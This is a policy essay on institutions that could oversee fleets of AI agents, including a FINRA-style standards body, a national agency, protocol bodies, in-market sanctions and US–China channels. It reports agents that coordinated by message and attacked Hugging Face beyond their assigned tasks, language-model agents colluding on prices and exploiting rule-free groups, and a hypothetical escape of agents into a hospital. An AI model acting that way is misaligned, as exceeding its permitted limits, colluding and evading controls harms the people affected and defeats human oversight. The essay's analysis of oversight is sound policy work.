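| A takes time | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| A rushes | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Each company gains 2 by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get 5 each, although they would prefer the 8 each would get if neither rushed. A penalty of more than 2 for rushing, or a reward of more than 2 for taking time, would make taking time the better choice whatever the other company did.

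Hassabis expects the "Frontier Lab" label to bring prestige, which could be such a reward. But a company would earn the label by building a model that scores well, so the label would reward ability more than care. A mandatory test would be more reliable, because a developer that skipped it would lose access to US customers.

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who directs research at the safety organisation LawZero, said he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules. He wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones and independent audits of whether companies met the standards, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*. Hassabis's proposal does not set a date for making the rules mandatory or specify who would decide that the tests were good enough.

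#### A coordinated slowdown

If the danger became serious enough, the Standards Body could coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs. Every developer in the example above would be better off if they all slowed down together.

However, competitors that agree to delay their products could face a claim under competition law. They would be safer if a law or a federal agency authorised the slowdown. The body would also need to check that each company was complying, perhaps by monitoring large training runs, but the proposal does not describe how.

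A slowdown in development could give researchers time to learn how to test groups of agents, but operators could keep running the agents they already had and add more that run on existing models.

### Support for the proposal

Within about a week, the idea had support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, considered it a good starting point for discussion. Kahn also reports qualified support from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who has generally opposed regulating technology but preferred such a body to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

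Developers had a practical reason to want agreed procedures. In June the government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Axios reports that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established process. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". A body with published tests would make decisions easier to predict, though some critics think it would mainly give Washington an easier way to block models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

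The proposal also suited the politics of the time. The Trump administration did not want a licensing system, and a private organisation that began with voluntary tests would not look like one. Taxpayers would not have to fund the organisation either. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that Washington should regulate frontier models but wanted a federal agency to do it.

### Criticism and the risk of industry capture

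Industry capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Critics say any organisation that depends on an industry for money, staff and technical advice runs this risk, and they point to FINRA's record.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerage firms over investors. FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, said its fines were too low and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted", it did not apply the label to any firm, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG advises law firms on securities cases, including disputes with brokers, so it is not neutral, but its count comes from public records that others could check.

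An AI standards body might be easier to capture than FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so the average member supplies about 0.03% of member fees, though large firms pay much more than small ones. If six AI developers shared the Standards Body's costs equally, each would supply about 17%. A developer could then gain influence by threatening to stop paying, especially while payment was voluntary.

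The body would also rely on the developers for its first tests, and many of the people able to run it would have worked for them or might hope to. An independent majority on the board would help if the companies did not choose those members. It would also help to require developers by law to pay a levy, ban staff from moving straight from the body to a developer, and publish the reasons for each decision.

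Others reject the model more completely. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said self-regulation is "not viable" and inevitably creates conflicts of interest. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called the plan "self-serving". In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

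These criticisms are strongest against a body that polices itself. Hassabis proposes federal oversight, which could limit capture if the supervising agency had enough expertise to challenge the body's conclusions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that how well a FINRA-style regulator works would depend on design choices. Hassabis's proposal leaves many of these open, including who appoints the board and which agency supervises the body.

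#### Foreign developers

Foreign companies would have little reason to cooperate at first. The only incentive Hassabis gives them is access to the US market, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety standards*. China had called for a global organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States.

Market access can be a strong incentive. Kahn compares it with medicines, where many countries rely in practice on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. But a government could build a dangerous model for its own military and never sell it in the United States. A developer could also publish an open model abroad. US companies might not be able to deploy it legally, but anyone who had downloaded it could keep running agents on it.

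### Whether the body exists

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have set up the Standards Body. Hassabis had hoped in July that it would be working by the end of the year.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the administration was considering the idea, in the form of an independent regulator that would vet models with the industry's help. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the SEC would have overseen the new body, according to Kahn.

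The signatories of the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, by contrast, agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), but the accord does not create an organisation that applies the same tests to every developer. Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report on technology's risks* reports that Bessent urged the industry to police itself a few days later. The new government task force described there has 120 days to report on AI's risks and what responsibility the federal government should have, so it should finish in early 2027.

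Congress may act after Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Members of both parties support bills that would make frontier developers adopt safety frameworks, but a Republican president would have to sign them or Congress would have to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. As of 4 December, federal oversight still rested largely on the voluntary accord, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

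Britain is pursuing international standards separately. Its AI Security Institute planned to publish details for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had spoken to Hassabis and Amodei about the risks. Much more work would be needed to get from standards for discussion to an organisation with staff, tests and a budget.

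### How far it would reach over fleets

The Standards Body's tests would include some for agents. They would check for deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails, and confirm that a model produces readable working notes so that people can follow its reasoning. These tests are useful for assessing a model, but Hassabis does not mention testing how several agents behave together. He also exempts non-frontier models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

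The table applies the proposal to cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Would the body have tested the models? | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face: agents on OpenAI's research model, about 95% of those involved | Probably not, because OpenAI kept the model for internal use | The whole group |
| The same attack: agents on GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, before release | What the agents did after finding one another |
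| Pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues on DeepSeek-R1 | Probably not, because the model is well behind today's frontier | Prices that rose without an agreement |
| Three agents and a power cut | Only if their models were Frontier-class | The combined effect of three correct decisions |
| A patchwork AGI | No, if every model in it were below the threshold | Abilities that only the network has |

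The first case shows a gap that exists however strong the model is, because the 30-day review depends on a release. Companies run some of their most capable agents internally for months, and may never release the models behind them.

The second case is a rough test of reviews before release. Axios reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly in early July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. Days later, agents running on one version of the model took part in the attack. This is weak evidence against such reviews, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for its own experiment and the department might not have examined groups of agents. But the case does show that a model can go through a government review without anyone learning how hundreds of copies will behave when they can exchange messages.

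The exemption could also cover more capable models over time. Suppose the best model scores 80 on the body's benchmarks this year and the threshold is 72. Next year the best model scores 100, and the body raises the threshold to 90. A new model that scores 80 would then be exempt, although it would be as capable as this year's best. It would probably be cheaper to run by then, so operators could deploy it in much larger numbers. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem but bring more and more small developers into the system.

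#### Could the tests catch up?

The best reply to these objections is that Hassabis designed the system to change. The body would update its tests regularly and could tighten the whole framework as new dangers appeared. For example, it could place 100 copies of a model in a sandbox with a shared message board and measure how readily they join a harmful plan. METR found that the agents in the July attack were generally inclined to help one another, and a test like this might detect that inclination in advance.

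Few developers supply the leading models, so such a test could reduce correlated failures across many fleets. The body could start with frontier models while researchers learn how to test more varied groups.

The updates would have to arrive in time. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another on 12 May and attacked Hugging Face 60 days later. If the body revised its tests every 91 days, a revision would have had about a two-in-three chance of falling within those 60 days. Even then, the revision would have helped only if OpenAI had told the body about the messages and the body had tested the research model.

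New tests alone would not bring exempt agents into the system. The Standards Body could lower its threshold, but start-ups would then face the burden that Hassabis wants to spare them. An open agent population is also hard to cover, because it has no release date and no developer who could submit it for review. Someone would have to test or monitor it while it was running, using information from many operators.

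FINRA comes closer to doing this than the proposed Standards Body would. Small brokerage firms have to join as well as large ones, and FINRA examines their conduct after they open for business. A FINRA subsidiary runs the Consolidated Audit Trail, the share-order database described earlier. A Standards Body modeled more closely on FINRA would therefore register the operators of agents and connect their records, as well as test developers' models.

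## Which institution should oversee fleets through 2036

Hassabis's Standards Body is only one candidate for overseeing agent fleets. Six designs are plausible up to 2036:

- **Sector regulators with a council.** Existing regulators keep their powers, and a council looks for dangers that cross their fields.
- **A national AI agency.** One new regulator deals with AI in every industry.
- **A self-regulatory organisation.** The industry funds its own overseer under government supervision, as Hassabis suggests.
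- **Protocol bodies.** These groups write the technical rules by which agents find, identify and pay one another.
- **Rules inside agent populations.** A marketplace's own software rewards, fines or blocks the agents that trade there.
- **An international body.** Governments set common rules or allow inspections.

An overseer must be able to monitor fleets run by different operators, compel evidence and stop a fleet. It also has to keep technical staff whom AI companies would like to hire, and resist capture by those companies. The table assumes that each body gets the powers its supporters want, though none has all of them today.

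| Design | See across operators? | Compel evidence? | Stop a fleet? | Keep technical staff? | Resist capture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators with a council | Yes, if members have to share data | Yes, from companies they regulate | Yes, in their own industries | Partly; each regulator has only a few experts | Fairly well; no single industry dominates |
| National AI agency | Yes, if the law covers operators as well as developers | Yes | Yes | Hard on ordinary government pay | Moderately; it would deal constantly with a few developers |
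| Self-regulatory organisation | Members only | From members | By suspending a member | Yes, on industry pay | Poorly without strong public supervision |
| Protocol bodies | Partly; they can see identities and connections | No | Partly, by cancelling credentials | Yes; companies lend engineers | Poorly; companies write the rules they use |
| Rules inside populations | Within one market | Only what the market records | Within that market | Needs few people | Depends on who owns the market |
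| International body | Only what governments pass on | Only if a treaty allows inspections | No; governments would have to act | Yes, if small | Better against companies than against governments |

The hardest choice is between a council and a national agency, because both could have strong legal powers.

### What financial supervisors did after 2008

Before 2008, financial supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound and paid too little attention to how likely banks were to fail together. Many banks then got into trouble at the same time, because they held similar assets and had lent to one another.

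Governments responded by creating councils to watch the whole system.

| Council | Main power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Oversight Council, United States (2010) | Place a company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision | It chose four companies. One won a court case in 2016, and the council had released the other three by late 2018. |
| European Systemic Risk Board, EU (2010) | Issue warnings and recommendations | Authorities must act or explain why they have not, but the board cannot force them to act. |
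| Financial Policy Committee, Britain (2013) | Direct other regulators to use certain tools | It cut an extra capital requirement to zero in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending. |

A council can identify a danger and still fail to prevent it. In 2018 the British committee examined the risk that pension funds which had borrowed against government bonds might have to sell them quickly. This happened in September 2022, when many funds sold at once. Their sales pushed prices down and forced further sales, until the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds. Other regulators supervised the funds, and many of the investment vehicles involved were legally based in Ireland or Luxembourg. A council for agents would often have to rely on other regulators too, including some abroad.

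Shared stress tests may be the most useful technique from financial regulation for overseeing fleets. In 2009 US regulators asked the 19 largest banks to estimate their losses in the same severe recession. A council could ask operators in one industry how their agents would respond to the same event.

Suppose it had asked the companies in the earlier power cut what would happen if electricity prices fell sharply one evening. Suppose also that the local network could absorb 800 megawatts (MW) of extra load.

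| Answer | Extra load on the network |
|---|---|
| The charging agent starts all 100,000 cars, at 7 kilowatts each | 700 MW |
| The trading agent holds back its batteries | 200 MW |
| Both happen | 900 MW |

Either answer alone would look safe, but together they exceed the limit by 100 MW. The council could find the problem by adding the two numbers, without running the agents together. But it would find only the dangers its staff thought to ask about, and operators might not know how their agents would respond.

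To fill this role, Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum would need the duty and data powers it now lacks, and a way to make its members act. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council can get data through the Office of Financial Research, which can issue subpoenas. But a council can only direct existing regulators, so a population of agents like Moltbook's might still fall outside every member's authority.

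### Amodei's agency and the aviation model

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed a new regulator in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He would treat frontier models like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve. A qualified third party would test the models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

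The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay gives the details:

- It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.
- They would publish a risk report every six months, which an independent evaluator would review.
- They would report critical safety incidents within 15 days.
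- The agency could seek fines, bar further releases until a developer corrected a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.
- To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court and let it act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk.

This would allow more oversight of fleets than Hassabis's plan. The risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones a developer sells, so they could have covered the research model behind most of the agents in the July attack. The agency could also stop every fleet that runs on a model by restricting that model after release, at least if the developer hosts it. But the duties fall on developers, so the agency would have no specific power over a badly run fleet of refund agents, or over three individually safe agents that together cause a power cut.

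The FAA approves aircraft designs, certifies airlines, and employs controllers who keep different airlines' planes apart. Amodei has borrowed mainly the first of these functions as a model for AI. An overseer of fleets of AI agents would also have to check operators and manage encounters between their agents.

The FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what such an agency can do and how it can fail. In March 2019, the FAA grounded every 737 MAX in the United States, three days after a second crash brought the death toll to 346. This was a sensible response to a correlated failure, because the planes all shared the same flawed control software. But the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and regulators in China and Europe grounded the plane first.

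An AI agency would be under similar pressure to rely on the companies' expertise. Anthropic admits that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, it suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best at random. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes a separate OpenAI plan because policymakers would have to build much of what it needs to work. Under that plan, an evaluator could not block a release. Congress could make hiring easier by letting an AI agency pay more than the normal federal scale, as it does for the SEC.

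Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own dominance. The size thresholds exempt start-ups, which partly answers this charge, but they also exempt fleets that run on start-ups' models.

A council of existing regulators is a better first step than a new agency. Its members already have legal powers and know their industries, and they can start sharing information before a legislature agrees on a new agency. The case for an agency becomes stronger if serious harm keeps falling outside every regulator's field, or if the council cannot make its members act. The agency could then chair the council, and the FCA or an energy regulator would still handle the cases it understands best.

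### Bodies that govern protocols

Agents from different companies need shared technical rules to exchange work. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit, hosts two of the main sets, Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol. Such bodies cannot fine anyone, but they may be able to exclude agents that break the rules.

Web browsers offer a precedent. A browser accepts a website's identity only if an approved company has certified it. In 2011 hackers used a Dutch certifier, DigiNotar, to issue false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within a month. Browser makers later pushed certifiers to record their certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for false ones.

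Protocol bodies could use the same method for agent identifiers. They could act faster than a court, and in many countries at once. But they could not demand an operator's private records, and an agent that lost its credentials might still use an ordinary browser. A few companies would also have great power over their competitors' agents without being accountable to the public.

So far, protocol builders have concentrated on making agents work together. Ruan checked the OpenClaw ecosystem against 64 functions drawn from a sociological theory of how societies hold together. In public documents, Ruan found evidence of at most about 19% of them, or 30% on the most generous assumptions, and other agent protocols had similar gaps. The percentage depends heavily on the chosen theory, and Ruan works for NetX, which sells infrastructure for agents. Still, the finding fits the wider picture, in which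 agents can communicate and pay but have few ways to settle disputes.

### Rules enforced inside a population

A marketplace can also set rules for how agents behave once they join. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) argues that the same agents can produce very different results under different rules. It draws seven principles from research on human institutions and applies them to scientific publishing.

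| Principle | How it might work in a journal for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. |
| Accountable authority | Agents earn editorial roles through good performance, and authors can appeal. |
| Separate functions | Reviewers decide whether a finding is sound; others decide how much attention it deserves. |
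| Independent viewpoints | Reviewers use different models and record their opinions before seeing anyone else's. |
| Criticism and correction | Publication is provisional, and agents earn rewards for well-founded challenges. |
| Human direction | People choose the goals and acceptable risks, while agents choose the methods. |
| Learning and adaptation | Researchers compare different rules in experiments and revise them. |

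Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal that applies five of these principles. Its rules are machine-readable, a public log records decisions, and operators remain accountable for their agents. He presents no results from the journal and warns that rules based on human behaviour may not work for agents. For example, an agent that loses its reputation can return under a new name, and credits for reviewing may encourage superficial reviews.

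#### A design that fines collusion

The simulated market in *Institutional AI* provides more direct evidence. Two companies run by language models decided how much of two products to make. The designers added an enforcement system that worked as follows:

1. Before trading began, the system published a list of possible sanctions (a warning, a fine and suspension) and the ways to return to good standing.
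2. Ordinary software checked public market data for signs of collusion, such as each company dominating one product.
3. If it found enough evidence, a separate program applied a sanction from the list and recorded it in a permanent log.
4. Each company's agent saw its status before making its next decision.

The system never changed an agent's decision. It tried to make collusion unprofitable, which requires that

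chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction ≥ extra profit from collusion.

Suppose a company earns $700 a round by competing and $1,000 by colluding, so colluding earns it an extra $300. In the experiment, fines rose from 35% of a round's profit to 75% and then 100%.

| Fine | Cost to the company | Chance of a fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $350 | 86% |
| 75% | $750 | 40% |
| 100% | $1,000 | 30% |

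A small first fine would deter only a company that was almost certain to be caught. Higher fines for repeat offences can make up for imperfect detection.

The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50% | 71% |
| A written ban in the agents' instructions | 44% | 69% |
| Enforced sanctions | 6% | 24% |

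The written ban had little effect on collusion, and agents running on one model colluded more when it was in place. Enforcement reduced collusion much more, but agents did not always comply. The system imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines in total.

The result may also overstate the benefit. The software looked for concentration and specialisation in the market, and the researchers used the same two measures to score collusion. Agents could have learned to avoid those signs while restricting competition in another way, and *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents might learn to exploit fixed thresholds. Profits fell by about 16%, but some of that fall came from the fines. The market also had only two companies.

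#### Do agents follow the rules?

The other evidence is mixed. *Artificial Institutions* (2026), a small experiment with four families of models, found that changing only the rules of a market altered prices and how buyers and sellers shared the gains. Agents clearly respond to rules, but that doesn't mean they obey them.

*PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that did not. Agents on GPT-4o, an older model, joined the group with punishments and cooperated. Agents on reasoning models joined the group without punishments and exploited it. If newer agents behave likewise, they could leave a market with strict rules for one without any. Even a population that behaves well may change as agents join and leave, which is why *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) treats lasting good behaviour as a property of the whole group. In July,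 OpenAI's agents respected signals such as HOLD and STOP from one another but ignored the limits of their assigned tasks.

In some settings, software can block a prohibited action before it happens, rather than leaving it to be punished afterward. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes an independent check between agents and a building's equipment that would block commands that break the rules. This would work even on an agent that fines would not deter. But the check would rely on a computer model of the building, which could be wrong, so someone would have to audit it and hear appeals. Ghoroghi sets out a research agenda and has not tested the system.

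Similar ideas are more than 20 years old. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) notes that earlier researchers built rules meant to work whatever was inside the agents, but mostly just asserted that the rules would work.

Enforced rules therefore look promising for individual markets. They still need an outside supervisor, because a marketplace that earns fees from its agents has a reason not to suspend the busiest ones. Regulators could approve and inspect these rules, much as the SEC approves the rules for halting share trading.

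### Nuclear inspections or aviation standards?

An operator in one country can easily run agents that act in another. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a US-led forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to encourage compliance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for air travel, offers a different model.

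| | IAEA | ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons | Set common standards for international flights |
| Method | Inspectors measure material and use cameras and seals | Countries regulate their own airlines, and ICAO audits their regulators |
| Reason to take part | Fear of other countries' weapons | Airlines want to fly abroad |
| Response to a breach | Report it to the UN Security Council | Other countries can restrict the airlines concerned |
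| Closest AI equivalent | Data centres that train frontier models | Agents that deal with each other across borders |

Inspections like those for nuclear material would make more sense for frontier training than for fleets of agents. Nuclear inspectors look for something physical and scarce, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. There is no comparable quantity for agents, which an operator can copy in seconds. Frontier training needs large data centres, which are few and hard to hide. Even then, a government could refuse inspections, as North Korea did when it expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002.

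Aviation is the better model for fleets. ICAO does not inspect every aircraft and cannot ground any, so countries enforce its standards by controlling access to their own markets. In May 2021 the FAA found that Mexico's regulator did not meet ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add US services for more than two years. A country could similarly restrict access for agents from places that do not register operators or preserve logs. The drawback is that ICAO takes about two years on average to adopt a standard.

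Amodei proposes a coalition that would begin with democracies, coordinate safety rules and deny advanced chips to adversaries. The coalition could agree on standards faster than a worldwide organisation. But it would at first exclude China, whose companies build leading open models that operators anywhere can use.

#### The US–China channel

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, with little success. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) explains that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift export controls.

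The US and China tried again in 2026 to set up a formal dialogue on AI. Beijing confirmed the plans in May, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised the two governments to exchange technical practices instead of negotiating an arms-control deal, and to send experts along with senior officials. Teams from both countries discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

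Days later, the United States and China agreed at a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, The Express Tribune reported (*China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

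The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would aim to share good practice in testing models and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. This suggests that the channel agreed in September was not yet working. Afterwards, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government appears to have reported using the incident channel.

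A working channel could be valuable even if it only passed on warnings. Suppose agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese hospital. Chinese officials might think the US government had attacked. A quick message could explain what had happened and help the hospital stop the agents. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a Fudan University researcher who wants the two countries to exchange safety-incident reports. It also quotes another expert who includes loss of control over AI agents among the risks the countries should assess together.

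The channel would not let either country demand evidence or stop the other's fleets. A treaty could, but Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

### A sequence that depends on events

Nobody knows when agents from several companies will cause a serious accident or handle most of a market. A plan for the next decade should therefore link new powers to measurable events.

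#### What present law allows

Governments can start now. Regulators can form a council by agreement, run common stress tests and require tested halts in markets they already supervise, such as electricity and shares. The FTC can order companies to describe their fleets. Public bodies can require identifiers and logs in their own contracts. The United States and China can open their incident channel without a treaty.

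Governments can also take emergency action, but their existing powers may be poorly suited to it. According to LawAI, which studies AI law, the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic formally barred only foreign nationals from its Fable 5 model, but the company had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. LawAI argues that the order amounted to an improvised licensing system and that Congress urgently needs to write a proper one.

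#### What needs new statutes or treaties

Most countries would need new laws to:

- make operators in every industry register and keep linked logs;
- create an investigator with subpoena powers and a duty to examine serious incidents;
- let an authority halt dealings among many companies' agents;
- set up a national agency and fund it through a levy.

Countries would need treaties to carry out inspections abroad and to have a reliable right to obtain records from another country. They can adopt common technical standards without a treaty.

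#### Possible triggers

The numbers below are illustrative. Lawmakers could choose others, but they should do so before a particular company has an interest in disputing them.

| Event | Measurable trigger | Response | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-operator incident | A death or a $10 million loss involves three or more operators' agents, and no authority explains it within 90 days | Independent investigator and compulsory linked logs | Statute |
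| Large market share | Agents place 25% of a market's orders by value for three months | Registered operators and a tested halt | Present law in some regulated markets; otherwise statute |
| Dependence on few models | Two agents chosen at random in an essential service have at least a 30% chance of sharing a model | Stress tests and backups that use another model or none | Same |
| Poor cooperation | More than 20% of large operators fail to provide data within a year of a council's request | Compulsory reports and an agency to enforce them | Statute |
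| Records held abroad | Investigators wait over 30 days for foreign records in three serious incidents in a year | Agreement on evidence and notification | Treaty |
| Dangerous training | Official testers in two countries find that a model can evade its developer's controls | Inspections of large training centres | Treaty |

The measure of dependence is easy to calculate. Suppose four models run 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the agents in a service. The chance that two agents share a model is

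0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30.

If failures have a correlation of 0.5 among agents on the same model and zero otherwise, the average correlation (ρ) is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. For 1,000 agents that each fail 1% of the time, the formula in the first section gives a standard deviation of about 39 failures, compared with about 3 if the agents failed independently.

Operators have to tell regulators which agents they run before regulators can apply this trigger or the one for market share.

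The attack on Hugging Face would not have met the cross-operator trigger, because OpenAI ran all the agents. Lawmakers may reasonably decide that the attack already justifies an independent investigator, as the sponsors of the ROOT CAUSE Act have. Triggers should set the latest point at which a government acts and leave it free to act sooner. Otherwise, operators could avoid new rules by keeping their agents' share of a market at 24%.

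### How forecasts change the sequence

In June 2026 Amodei predicted that if current trends continued for another year or two, AI would probably become equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That would mean between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Hassabis gave a slower forecast in May, expecting AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029.

The two forecasts describe different milestones, and neither is neutral evidence of what will happen, because both men were running companies that sell AI.

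New institutions take years to build. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, Congress took 22 months to create the US financial council, which took another three years to choose its first companies for closer supervision. If a serious cross-operator incident happened in January 2028 and governments moved at the same pace, a new law would pass in November 2029 and an overseer would first use its main power in late 2032. That would be more than four years too late on Amodei's forecast and about two years too late on Hassabis's. Governments would have time to learn from incidents before creating an overseer only if progress were slower than either man expects, as in the table's slow case.

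| Step | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Council, data requests and market halts | Begin now, with weekly reports from the largest fleets | Begin now, with trials in a few industries |
| New statutes | Pass them before an incident; a trigger activates the powers | Pass them as investigations show which powers are missing |
| National agency | Set it up early, starting with frontier models and developers' internal fleets | Create it only if the council leaves serious gaps |
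| Rules inside populations | Use simple limits and automatic stops | Compare different rules in experiments before requiring any |
| International work | Give priority to the incident channel and inspections of training centres | Give priority to shared identifiers, logs and evidence rules |

The early steps are much the same in both columns because fleets have already caused harm without AGI. The columns differ mainly in whether lawmakers grant stronger powers before knowing exactly how those powers will be used.

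A government that plans for fast progress may pay for an agency it does not yet need, or burden operators with poorly designed rules. It could limit both problems by letting unused powers expire after three years unless the legislature renews them. If a government wrongly plans for slow progress, it might have no authority over the fleets when it first needs to stop them. Repealing an unused law is easier than passing a new one in an emergency, so governments should prepare the stronger powers early and activate them only when a trigger is met.
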